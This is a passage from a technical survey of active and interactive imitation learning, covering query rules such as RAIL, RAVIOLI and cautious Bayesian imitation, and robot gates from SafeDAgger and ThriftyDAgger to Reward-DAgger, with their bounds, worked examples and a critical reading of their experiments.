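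*Active Imitation Learning* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014) adapted this idea to control. Ideally, the unlabelled examples would be states the expert visits, but the learner can reach step 50 of an expert run only by asking what to do at every earlier step, which takes as much expert effort as a demonstration. Picking from all possible states also works badly. In the paper's bicycle-balancing task, the bicycle is already falling in many of these states and no action can save it. A learner that chooses queries only by uncertainty keeps asking about such states, and the answers are useless.

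Their algorithm, RAIL, takes its states from the learner's own policy, running in a simulator without the expert. It works in T rounds, one for each step of the task. In each round, it runs the previous policy to collect states, and an active learner queries the expert about some of them until a new policy has an error rate of at most ε on the collected states. The starting policy can be arbitrary because its runs begin where the expert's do, so the learner can learn the first step in the first round. The next policy then mostly reaches the right states at step two, so the learner can learn the second step in the second round, and so on. Each round adds at most Tε to the probability that the policy leaves the expert's path. After T rounds this probability is at most T²ε, and a policy that leaves the path loses at most T points, so the shortfall is at most εT³.

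For T = 100 and a target shortfall of 1, the error rate has to be one in a million. If the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, reaching that rate takes on the order of T log(T³) labels, or about 1,400, ignoring constants and the size of the policy class. Judah and colleagues compared this with the best bound then known for demonstrations, which gives a million labels. The later logarithmic-loss bound reduces that to about T², or 10,000, so the advantage is now about sevenfold.

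Active learning saves labels only if the states on which good candidate policies disagree become rare as the candidates improve. If those states stay common, RAIL's bound can be T times worse than the older bound for demonstrations. The guarantee also becomes useless if no candidate matches the expert. For example, with an unavoidable error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows a shortfall of 1,000 points in a task worth only 100.

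The practical version, RAIL-DA, keeps all its labels and queries one state per round. It trains a committee of five policies, each on a different random resample of the labels, and runs each one in the simulator. It then picks the state with the highest score, which is the committee's disagreement multiplied by how common similar states are in the simulated runs. The second factor makes it less likely to query odd states that a good policy would rarely meet.

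On the cart-pole balancing task, RAIL-DA matched the expert with 30 to 35 labels. Labelling states in order along the expert's run took about 100, but this is a weak baseline because a run lasted 5,000 steps and 100 labels covered only its first 2%. A stronger baseline asked about random states from the learner's own simulated runs, but still did worse than RAIL-DA on all four control tasks. So the choice of question helped, as well as the variety of states. On the bicycle task, RAIL-DA needed just over 50 labels. A version that asked 100 questions per round got worse over its first 100 questions, because they all came from policies that soon crashed. The experts in the control tasks were programs, and the comparison didn't include DAgger.

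Judah and colleagues also tested confidence-based autonomy, an earlier method by Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso in which the learner asks for help whenever its policy's confidence falls below a threshold. On cart-pole, the learner stopped asking too early and never reached the expert's level. Starting with more data helped, but a learner trying to save labels starts with little, and its confidence is least reliable then.

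### Asking when plausible models disagree

A learner can decide when to query the expert by checking whether any other model that fits the expert's answers would choose a different action, which is safer than relying on the policy's own confidence. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) turns this test into an algorithm called RAVIOLI and proves limits on its mistakes and queries. The expert can be noisy. For example, a driver might answer "right" 70% of the time and "left" 30% of the time in the same state. The learner's target is the more likely answer, and the margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely actions, here 0.4.

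At each state, RAVIOLI takes the action its current model predicts. It calculates Δ, the largest difference between this model's prediction and that of any other model still consistent with the answers so far. With two actions, a prediction can be a number between −1 (certainly left) and 1 (certainly right). The margin is the prediction's distance from zero. If the current prediction is 0.4 and Δ is 0.5, the plausible values run from −0.1 to 0.9. Some plausible model predicts left, so the learner asks. Once further answers have reduced Δ to 0.3, the range is 0.1 to 0.7, and the learner does not need to ask because every plausible model predicts right.

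Suppose the learner trains for N runs of T steps and has B candidate models for each step. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

total shortfall ≤ T·L + T² log B / m²

queries ≤ T·L + T² E log B / m²

The margin m can take any value, and L is the number of close calls over all N runs, meaning steps at which the expert's best policy would face a margin of m or less. E is the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of states where, for each state, some model is nearly right on all the earlier states but clearly wrong on that one. E is about the number of features for a linear model and about the number of states for a lookup table.

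If the expert never faces a close call, L is zero and neither bound grows with N, except logarithmically. The average shortfall per run and the share of states that need a label then both shrink towards zero.

The proof follows each run up to the learner's first mistake. Until then, the learner is in the same states the expert would have reached. If it doesn't ask in one of these states, all plausible models gave the same action there, so that action is almost certainly right. A first mistake therefore happens in a state where the learner asks, and either the expert's choice between actions was close or the model's estimate was off by more than m. Errors this large can occur only about log B / m² times at each step, because the expert's answers correct them. Each mistake can spoil the rest of the run, which explains the extra factor of T.

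L depends only on the situations along the expert's own route. A driver may be sure what to do on an ordinary road but not in the middle of a skid. The original DAgger analysis requires good answers wherever the learner goes, including in the skid, while this analysis requires the expert to be confident only on the road.

The query bound is far too large to use as a budget. With T = 100, log B = 20, E = 10 and m = 0.5, it gives 8 million labels. Visiting that many states would take 80,000 runs, so in any shorter training period the learner could ask at every step without exceeding the bound. Some dependence on a quantity like E is also unavoidable. For single decisions rather than sequences, Sekhari and colleagues constructed a set of only √N models on which any learner that asks fewer than √N questions in N rounds can have a total regret of at least √N.

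They also proved that when the expert is noisy, a learner limited to demonstrations may need on the order of 2^T of them, even if the expert's margin is always above a quarter. This doesn't contradict the logarithmic-loss result, which assumes a deterministic expert. With a noisy expert, the learner has to do better than the demonstrations it sees. An expert who picks the best of two actions with probability 5/8 gets 20 steps in a row right about once in 12,000 runs, so demonstrations may rarely show the states a good policy would reach, while an interactive learner can go to those states and ask the expert what to do there.

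Computing Δ exactly means searching through all the models that fit the data, and Sekhari and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms aren't computationally efficient beyond simple classes such as linear functions. For their cart-pole experiment, they used a network with four hidden units. At each step, they trained a second network to match the first on the labelled states while differing from it as much as possible on the current state. The method needed more rounds than DAgger but far fewer labels to reach a high score. Its results also depended on how heavily they penalised the second network for mismatches, and were mostly poor when the penalty was light. The algorithm also requires the number of runs in advance.

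RAVIOLI acts before it gets the expert's answer, so the answer comes too late to prevent a mistake. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot on a cliff path needs the answer before it acts.

### Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a learner that never gets to start again. For example, if a learner imitating a sales representative offends a client by email, nobody can restart the relationship. When the learner asks, the expert chooses the action that is carried out. The learner copies the expert's action probabilities instead of looking for the best action. RAVIOLI may keep asking in a state where the expert is undecided between two actions, but this learner can stop once its hypotheses agree that the expert picks each one half the time.

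The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the expert's policy and gives each a prior weight. After every answer, it updates the weights with Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
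3. It takes each action with this lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the expert.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to "left" and 0.1 to "right", while the other assigns 0.5 to each. The minimum probability across the two hypotheses is 0.5 for left and 0.1 for right. The learner goes left by itself with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.1. These add up to 0.6, so it asks with probability 0.4. If both hypotheses had assigned 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, the minima would have added up to 1 and the learner would not have asked.

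A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more questions but makes it less likely that the learner discards the true one. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, it stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The limit on queries uses θ, the probability of asking at a given step. Over the learner's whole life, with A available actions,

expected sum of θ³ ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³

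Because this sum is finite, θ tends to zero, which Cohen and colleagues call convergence in mean cube. The learner may still never stop asking. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and go on asking forever. Someone would have to stay available, and after each question nothing could happen until they answered.

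The learner's caution also limits harm. As long as the true hypothesis is in the leading set, the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the expert would. Including the times when the expert acts, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times the expert's. In the example, if the first hypothesis is true, "right" happens with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, compared with the expert's 0.1. An event that the expert would never cause therefore can't happen while the true hypothesis is in the set. For events that the expert would cause with a small probability, Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit that goes to zero as that probability does. This requires the world to respond the same way whoever chose the action.

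That limit shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and two actions. Keeping the true hypothesis with 99% probability requires an α of 1/100,000, which makes the bound on the sum of θ³ about 5 × 10¹⁹. A learner that asked at every step would stay within that bound for about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. The limit on harmful events drops below 100% only for events that the expert would cause with probability below about e^(−3,600,000). In practice, the guarantee is useful only for things the expert would never do, and even then there is a 1% chance of losing the true hypothesis.

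The algorithm performs much better than its bound in a toy example. An imitator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. It has 531,441 hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 trials of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions on average, and no client quit. Only about 12,300 of those steps required a recommendation, so it asked a question on about 4% of them. If all hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's bound would be about 10⁵⁰ questions. However, the expert's true policy was among the hypotheses, and the tastes were simple enough for a computer to keep track of every hypothesis.

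Neither is likely with a real person. If the true policy isn't on the list, the leading hypotheses may agree on something wrong, and the learner then stops asking when it still needs help. All rules that query when hypotheses disagree have this weakness. The exact calculation is also intractable for realistic sets of hypotheses. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say that how to find a workable approximation is an open question. They think a group of separately trained models may be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important hypotheses.

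### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

Some of these difficulties come from the Bayesian approach. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces it with the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. Under this assumption, using the expert's answer from a nearby input adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs. The learner also has only a single run, and the goal is to avoid catastrophe throughout it.

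This assumption alone isn't enough. They proved that if the share of steps with a query goes to zero, the learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the expert never would. In their proof, they divide the inputs into many small sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner choose in another. A learner with few queries has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

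If the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the usual setting, where mistakes are not fatal, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a query go to zero under the algorithm. It occasionally asks the expert at random to find out which candidate policies are good. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the expert gave the answer the algorithm is about to use.

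They go to zero slowly, though. For K steps and inputs described by d numbers, the query bound grows as K^((4d+1)/(4d+2)). Over a million steps, this gives about 100,000 queries when d is 1 and about 720,000 when d is 10, ignoring constants. The algorithm also has to track a set of candidate policies that can be very large. The proof compares the learner with the expert on the inputs the learner receives, so it doesn't count the harm from actions that lead to worse situations later. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a learner with one life can do well while querying on a vanishing share of steps when its actions have lasting effects.

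## Simulation tests of rules that let the robot decide when to ask

The algorithms with these guarantees ask too often or take too much computation for most robots, so practical systems use simpler gates. A robot gate has a signal that should rise when the policy is likely to fail, a threshold above which the expert steps in, and usually a rule for returning control to the policy. Most of the evidence on how well these gates work comes from simulations in which a program plays the expert.

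### Early gates

Confidence-based autonomy (2009) can measure confidence by how familiar the current state is, for example by its distance from the nearest state in the training data. Cai, Peng and Zhou note in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) that such measures work poorly when an observation contains very many numbers, as a camera image does.

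*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) presents SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's steering angle differs from the expert's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts that it does, the expert drives and the learner adds those states to its data. The policy gets control back as soon as the prediction changes. Zhang and Cho chose a threshold that marked about a fifth of the first training examples as unsafe.

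Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based expert that could read the exact positions of all the cars. SafeDAgger added 70,000 labelled states over three rounds, after which its policy drove perfectly on three test tracks. DAgger improved much more slowly. It collected up to 390,000 states per round, but Zhang and Cho trained it on a random selection of the same size as SafeDAgger's. By their count, DAgger used many times more labels. However, DAgger could have made the random selection before asking for labels, and would then have needed only 70,000 too. The experiment is good evidence that the states SafeDAgger chose were more useful than random ones, but weaker evidence that SafeDAgger needs far fewer labels.

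*EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by Kunal Menda and colleagues, trains several policies on the same task and uses the variance of their actions to measure uncertainty. The robot acts by itself only if the uncertainty is low and its action is close to the expert's. Checking the second condition requires an expert action at every step, as Biré, Kobanda and colleagues point out in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024). The full rule may make the robot safer, but a human expert still has to steer all the time.

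A single threshold can also make control switch rapidly between the robot and the expert. If SafeDAgger's prediction hovers around the threshold, the expert may take control for two steps, hand it back for three and then take it again. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) solved this by using separate thresholds for starting and ending help. Help starts when SafeDAgger's network predicts a difference above β_H. It ends only when the actual difference between the expert's action and the policy's falls below a smaller threshold, β_R. The system can measure the actual difference because the expert is already acting. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions so that the data cover more of the states around the problem.

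They measure the expert's burden as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions)

where L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, so they cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40, although the expert supplies 20 actions in both cases.

On three simulated walking robots, with trained neural networks as experts, LazyDAgger performed about as well as DAgger with 88% fewer expert actions. It also switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger. In a simulated cloth-smoothing task, it switched less often than SafeDAgger but used more expert actions, so whether it saved effort depends on L.

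### ThriftyDAgger

A large difference between the robot's action and the expert's isn't always a problem. A robot gripper can move through empty space along many paths, but a small error while it is closing on an object can ruin the task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combined novelty with an estimate of the risk of failure.

For novelty, they train five policies on different random resamples of the expert's data. Novelty(s) is the variance of the five policies' outputs in state s, averaged over the components of the action. The risk estimate uses a function Q, which the system learns from past runs:

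Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^(t′−t) · 1(s_t′ is a goal state) ]

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The sum runs over the current step t and all later steps t′, assuming the robot takes action a now and follows its own policy afterwards. Since an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, Q is roughly the probability of success, slightly reduced for successes that take a long time. With a discount γ of 0.9999, if the robot has an 80% chance of finishing and needs about 100 more steps, Q is about 0.79 and the risk is 0.21. The system learns Q by adjusting its estimate towards 1 in goal states and towards γ times the estimate for the next state in all other states.

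The person takes over if

Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s, π(s)) > β_h

and the robot gets control back when both

‖π(s) − expert's action‖² < δ_r and Risk(s, π(s)) < β_r

The user chooses α_h, the share of steps at which the robot may call for help, instead of setting these four thresholds by hand. The start thresholds δ_h and β_h are set so that a share α_h of the robot's past states lies above each one. With α_h at 1% and 10,000 past states, 100 states lie above each threshold. For handing control back, δ_r is the average difference between the robot's and the person's actions on the states in the person's data, and β_r is the median risk over the robot's past states.

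The whole algorithm goes like this:

1. The person records demonstrations, and the five policies learn from them by behaviour cloning.
2. The robot runs the learned policy without help. The system trains Q on these runs and the demonstrations, and calculates the thresholds.
3. Each new episode starts with the robot in control. At every step, the system checks novelty and risk, and the person takes over if either is too high.
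4. While the person is in control, the system adds each state and action to the expert data. After every action, it checks whether the robot can have control back.
5. When the episode ends, the system recalculates the thresholds and retrains the policies on all the expert data. It then collects some fresh unaided runs and updates Q.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of episodes.

In the main simulation test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The expert was a real person using a keyboard, which is unusual in this literature, although the simulator paused until they pressed a key. Each method started with 30 demonstrations (2,687 state-action pairs), and the interactive methods then ran for 10,000 steps, with α_h at 1% for ThriftyDAgger. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to step in. The table excludes the starting demonstrations.

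| Method | Takeovers | Further expert actions | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, extra demonstrations | None | 1,317 | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49% |

ThriftyDAgger had the best final policy, but it also received by far the most expert data. Its 1% budget limits how often takeovers start, not how long they last. The average takeover lasted about 49 actions, so the person controlled the robot for 42% of the steps. Hoque and colleagues attribute the long takeovers to the cautious rule for handing control back. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger, 73% to 57%, may come partly from having more than twice as much new expert data. Behaviour cloning received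 less than a third as much expert data as ThriftyDAgger, so its 24% isn't a fair baseline either.

If L now covers the time for both switches of a takeover, the burden formula gives 84L + 4,153 for ThriftyDAgger and 334L + 1,540 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the lower burden only if L is above about 10 actions. For its burden to be lower than HG-DAgger's, L would have to be above about 60, though this leaves out the time that an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching. A user study in the same paper measured that time as well.

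In a second task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger used 4,196 further expert actions and HG-DAgger used 2,858, but ThriftyDAgger's final policy succeeded less often (52% of the time, compared with 56%). Neither experiment included plain DAgger, so they don't show how many labels ThriftyDAgger saves.

### Gates that measure unfamiliar states

Disagreement between policies is a less useful sign of trouble when there are several good ways to do a task. If a robot can go around an obstacle on either side, one policy may steer left and another right, so their actions differ greatly even in a familiar state. One solution is to ignore the actions and check only whether the state is familiar.

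The method of Biré and colleagues, RND-DAgger, does this with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor learns to reproduce the target's output on states in the training data. The signal is the predictor's error,

m(s) = ‖target(s) − predictor(s)‖²

m(s) is small on familiar states and usually larger on others, because the predictor was not trained on them. The expert takes over when m(s) exceeds a threshold, which was twice the average m(s) on the training data in all three tasks. The policy gets control back only after m(s) has stayed below the threshold for W steps in a row, where W was 5 or 30 depending on the task.

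The tasks were a racing game, a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and a 3D maze. The experts were two trained policies and a path-planning program. Every method collected the same number of labelled states, so the comparison measures how useful each method's labels were, not how many labels it saved. In the maze, the final success rate was 72% for RND-DAgger, 63% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for LazyDAgger and 45% for DAgger. In the racing game, all four scored between 94% and 95%, and on HalfCheetah the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

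RND-DAgger reduced the expert's work more clearly. In the racing game, it called the expert 368 times, compared with 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger and 3,437 for LazyDAgger. In the maze, it needed expert actions for 27 minutes of play, while EnsembleDAgger needed them for 86. On HalfCheetah, however, LazyDAgger called the expert less than half as often as RND-DAgger.

The waiting period W may matter as much as the signal. Without it, RND-DAgger called the HalfCheetah expert 1,985 times instead of 708. When Biré and colleagues added the same waiting period to EnsembleDAgger, its success rate in the maze rose from 63% to 71%, nearly matching RND-DAgger's. EnsembleDAgger still required about three times as much expert time, because it needs the expert's action at every step.

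In a small test of the racing game with a real person, RND-DAgger did about as well as HG-DAgger with a similar amount of data. The person spent less time at the screen with RND-DAgger, because the game could run faster than normal when nobody had to watch. However, the person had to take control of a moving car as soon as the system signaled, which could be dangerous outside a game.

In CRSAIL, the method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, the policy controls the whole run, and the expert labels some of the states afterwards instead of taking over. CRSAIL chooses which states to ask about using the distance from each state to the fifth-nearest state that already has an expert label.

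The system chooses the cut-off R using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds from past data. It runs the first policy for some episodes without the expert, calculates the distance for every state visited, and sets R so that a chosen share α of the distances exceed it. If later states came from the same distribution, the learner would query the expert in about a share α of them. But the distribution shifts as the policy changes, so the formal guarantee no longer holds.

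In the main experiments α was 0.93 or 0.95, so the learner asks about nearly everything at first. Because R is fixed, more states have five labelled neighbours within distance R as the labelled data grow, and the learner asks less. When the researchers recalculated R during training, the query rate hardly fell.

This study has the most direct comparison with DAgger of the recent studies here. The tasks were balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object to a target with a robot arm (Pusher) and making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper). Trained neural networks served as the experts. The table shows the average number of labels when every method started with 1,000 demonstrated pairs. Every run of every method reached at least 95% of the expert's score.

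| Task and count | DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, labels to reach expert level | 1,903 | 1,161 | 175 | 164 |
| Pendulum, labels in the whole run | 15,545 | 1,960 | 1,843 | 254 |
| Pusher, labels to reach expert level | 480 | 293 | 490 | 260 |
| Pusher, labels in the whole run | 2,000 | 1,415 | 1,294 | 708 |
| Hopper, labels to reach expert level | 3,930 | 1,969 | 1,514 | 1,821 |
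| Hopper, labels in the whole run | 10,198 | 8,879 | 2,991 | 2,928 |

The paper's main result is that CRSAIL saves up to 96% of the labels compared with DAgger. That figure covers the whole run, including labels DAgger collects after its policy is good enough, when a person would probably have stopped. On Pusher, CRSAIL saves 65% of the labels over the whole run but only 46% by the time the policy reaches expert level. Counting the 1,000 starting pairs as well, CRSAIL needs 1,260 labels to reach that level and DAgger needs 1,480, a saving of 15%. On the pendulum, the saving up to expert level is 91% with 1,000 starting pairs but only 27% with 10,000.

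Hopper is hard for CRSAIL because the expert usually falls after a few hops. The labelled data therefore include states from falls, so the robot can be close to labelled states without doing well. On Hopper, ThriftyDAgger reached expert level with fewer labels than CRSAIL at every size of starting dataset, although three of its 25 runs never reached that level.

### Gates that use the policy's own training

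Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use a diffusion policy's skill at removing noise as a signal. During training, the system adds noise to an expert's action sequence, and the network learns to undo it. The training loss is the network's squared error at this job. When the robot is running, Diff-DAgger takes the action sequence that the policy has just produced, adds noise to it many times over, and averages the same loss:

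signal(o, a) = average over noise and noise levels of ‖correct answer − network's answer‖²

Here o is the robot's observation and a is its planned action sequence. When a familiar situation has two good routes, the loss is low for either one because the network was trained on both. The loss tends to be high in unfamiliar situations.

Diff-DAgger usually sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the loss on the training data, and in most tasks the expert takes over when the loss exceeds the threshold twice in a row. The expert also takes over if the robot runs out of time. Diff-DAgger has no rule for handing control back, since the expert finishes the episode.

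The simulated tasks were stacking a cube, pushing a T-shaped block and plugging in a charger, and the experts were motion planners and trained policies. In one version of the pushing task, one expert preferred to turn the block clockwise and another anticlockwise. Diff-DAgger asked for help in every run that was going to fail, while EnsembleDAgger did so in 29%. But Diff-DAgger also asked in 48% of the runs that would have succeeded.

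Every method trained on the same number of expert demonstrations, 60 or 100 depending on the task, with each takeover counted as one demonstration. On the hardest task, plugging in a charger, Diff-DAgger's final policy succeeded 84% of the time with camera images as input, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning, which used only ordinary demonstrations. The other two query rules, ThriftyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, did no better than behaviour cloning, at 47% and 37%. The gap was smaller on stacking, where Diff-DAgger reached 94% and behaviour cloning 85%. Lee and colleagues didn't test plain DAgger, so they have no figure for how many labels the query rules saved.

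AIM, the method of Cai and colleagues, learns when an expert would step in. In one of their driving examples, the car ahead suddenly turns right and the expert wants to take over, but the variance between EnsembleDAgger's policies stays below its threshold. AIM trains a function of the state and the robot's action, with a target of −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the policy's own action if the two differ too much. A further training step passes high values back to earlier states, so that the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when the function's value exceeds a threshold, set at the value that 5% of its past states exceed. It regains control when its actions are close to the expert's again. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions have a target of +1, and the robot asks less often.

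In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, AIM reached 82% success with about 1,900 expert actions. The expert, a trained neural network, reached 84%. ThriftyDAgger reached 58% and EnsembleDAgger 60%, with about 2,000 actions each. In MiniGrid, a simple game of rooms and doors, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger used 2,000 and reached 42%.

HG-DAgger reached 61% in MetaDrive with 900 expert actions. Cai and colleagues stopped it after 2,000 steps because they count every step that the expert watches as effort. Counting this way is reasonable for a human supervisor, but it left HG-DAgger with less than half as much expert data as AIM. They did not compare against plain DAgger.

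No people took part in these experiments. In the first two runs, where AIM learns when the expert intervenes, the neural expert stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, the same test used in AIM's training targets. The results show that AIM can learn this rule, but a person may step in for other reasons, or too late, and that might be much harder for AIM to learn.

### Costs outside the query count

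When the expert is a program that can answer a million questions, it is easy to overlook the expert data used to choose a gate's settings. Biré and colleagues searched for the best settings of each method on each task and reported the results for those. For RND-DAgger, they considered four thresholds and seven waiting periods, which make 28 combinations, as well as several network sizes. Each combination tried needs its own training run and expert answers. If a run takes 500 labels, trying ten settings takes 5,000, which could easily be more than the gate saves.

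The CRSAIL researchers chose settings for the rival methods in a similar way. Where no published settings existed, they tried a range and picked the one with the lowest query rate at which most runs still succeeded. They left out LazyDAgger because it was unstable in their pilot tests and often failed to ask for help, but a simplified version with tuned thresholds worked reasonably well in the experiments of Biré and colleagues. ThriftyDAgger's results vary just as much. It produced the best policy on the ring task but did slightly worse than behaviour cloning on the charger task. Because results differ this much between papers, a gate's success in the paper that introduced it is weak evidence that it will work on a new robot.

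Calibration also uses data that the query counts leave out. SafeDAgger collects a separate set of expert-labelled states to train its safety network. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate needed ten unaided test episodes every 2,000 steps in the ring task, and something has to judge whether each episode succeeded. CRSAIL's calibration runs need no expert labels, but they use robot time outside its training budget. On a physical robot, someone may have to reset the scene after each of these runs.

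Testing with scripted experts also obscures a problem with handing control back. LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger and AIM all wait to return control until the robot's action is close to the expert's. That works if the expert always does the same thing in the same state, but Biré and colleagues argue that people vary, so the difference may stay large even when the robot is doing fine. This might partly explain ThriftyDAgger's long takeovers with a human expert.

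### Reward-DAgger

In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tried to avoid retuning the gate for every task and every new version of the policy. Their gate relies on Robometer-4B, a pretrained model that uses camera images and a written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. Since this estimate doesn't depend on how the policy works, the gate can stay the same while the policy changes.

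The gate looks for two patterns. A sudden drop in progress suggests that the robot has undone something, for example by dropping an object. A plateau suggests that it is stuck. To detect them, the gate calculates the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between progress and time. This is 1 if progress rises at every step, −1 if it falls at every step and around 0 if there is no trend. The expert takes over if either of these conditions holds:

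- Over the last 75 steps, ρ < −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that window.
- Over the last 225 steps, ρ < 0.

In the simulator, which runs at 20 steps a second, the windows are about 4 and 11 seconds long. The expert then finishes the episode.

A small example with windows of 5 and 10 steps shows how this works. Suppose a robot lifts a block, which then slips out of its gripper, and the progress estimates are

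0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.47, 0.41, 0.33, 0.30

At the eighth step, the last five values are 0.42, 0.50, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.33. Their ranks, counting from the lowest, are 3, 5, 4, 2 and 1. For n values without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a value's rank and its position in time. The squared differences are 4, 9, 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 34, so ρ is −0.7 and the expert does not take over. One step later, the last five values fall at every step, from 0.50 to 0.30. Now ρ is −1 and the drop is 0.20, so the expert takes over. If the values had fallen only from 0.502 to 0.498, ρ would also be −1, but the drop would be too small to trigger a takeover.

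Now suppose that the robot keeps trying to grasp the block and missing:

0.51, 0.54, 0.49, 0.55, 0.52, 0.48, 0.56, 0.50, 0.53, 0.47

No group of five values falls steadily enough to meet the first condition. But over all ten values, ρ is about −0.24, which meets the second condition, so the robot calls the expert.

Li and colleagues chose the window lengths and thresholds using four tasks from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, and then left them unchanged. Settings tuned on a single task didn't transfer reliably to others. Settings tuned on three tasks lost almost no accuracy, on average, when applied to a fourth, though they detected failures about 7% later. A team would therefore still need to tune the settings, but might only have to do so once.

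In the simulated training runs, the expert was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and the learner was a smaller diffusion policy. Each method received 3,000 expert state-action pairs per round for three rounds. Reward-DAgger had the highest final success on two of the four tasks and was competitive on the other two. The researchers chose tasks on which the expert could usually recover from the learner's failures, which probably makes takeovers look more useful than they would be in general.

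The next test used the same settings on a real robot arm, with π0.5 as the learner and a person as the expert. Each method received 1,500 expert state-action pairs in each of two rounds. The last column shows the return on human effort, which is the success of the robot and expert together divided by a measure of how often the expert is needed.

| Task | Gate | Success at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Return on human effort (start, round 1, round 2) |
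|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | Reward-DAgger | 65% | 75% | 80% | 0.667, 0.731, 0.643 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 65% | 70% | 55% | 0.606, 0.556, 0.513 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 65% | 75% | 70% | 0.588, 0.783, 0.600 |
| Put a marker in a cup | Reward-DAgger | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.541, 0.533, 0.588 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 20% | 25% | 25% | 0.526, 0.474, 0.424 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 20% | 35% | 40% | 0.548, 0.435, 0.478 |
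| Move bread to a bowl | Reward-DAgger | 35% | 40% | 45% | 0.594, 0.606, 0.645 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 35% | 35% | 50% | 0.559, 0.500, 0.526 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 35% | 20% | 30% | 0.500, 0.346, 0.528 |
| Empty a basket | Reward-DAgger | 75% | 85% | 90% | 0.588, 0.714, 0.769 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 75% | 70% | 80% | 0.526, 0.486, 0.563 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 75% | 70% | 80% | 0.545, 0.613, 0.773 |

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so one trial changes it by 5 points. ThriftyDAgger's fall from 70% to 55% on stacking is a difference of three trials and could easily be chance. A policy with a constant true success rate of 65% would score 70% or more in about 42% of such tests and 55% or less in about 24%.

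Across the four tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 39 of 80 trials. After two rounds, Reward-DAgger succeeded in 51, Diff-DAgger in 44 and ThriftyDAgger in 42. Reward-DAgger's lead is encouraging, but a gap of seven to nine trials out of 80 could still be due to chance. The real-robot scores for return on human effort are also partly hypothetical, because nobody took over in the test runs. Instead, a person judged whether an expert could still have saved the run when the gate called for help.

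The choice of progress model may matter too. With RynnValue-4B instead and the same settings, final success was 70% rather than 80% on stacking and 25% rather than 40% on the marker task. None of the experiments included plain DAgger or a policy trained on 3,000 extra pairs from full demonstrations, so they show how the gates compare with each other but not whether using a gate is better than using none.

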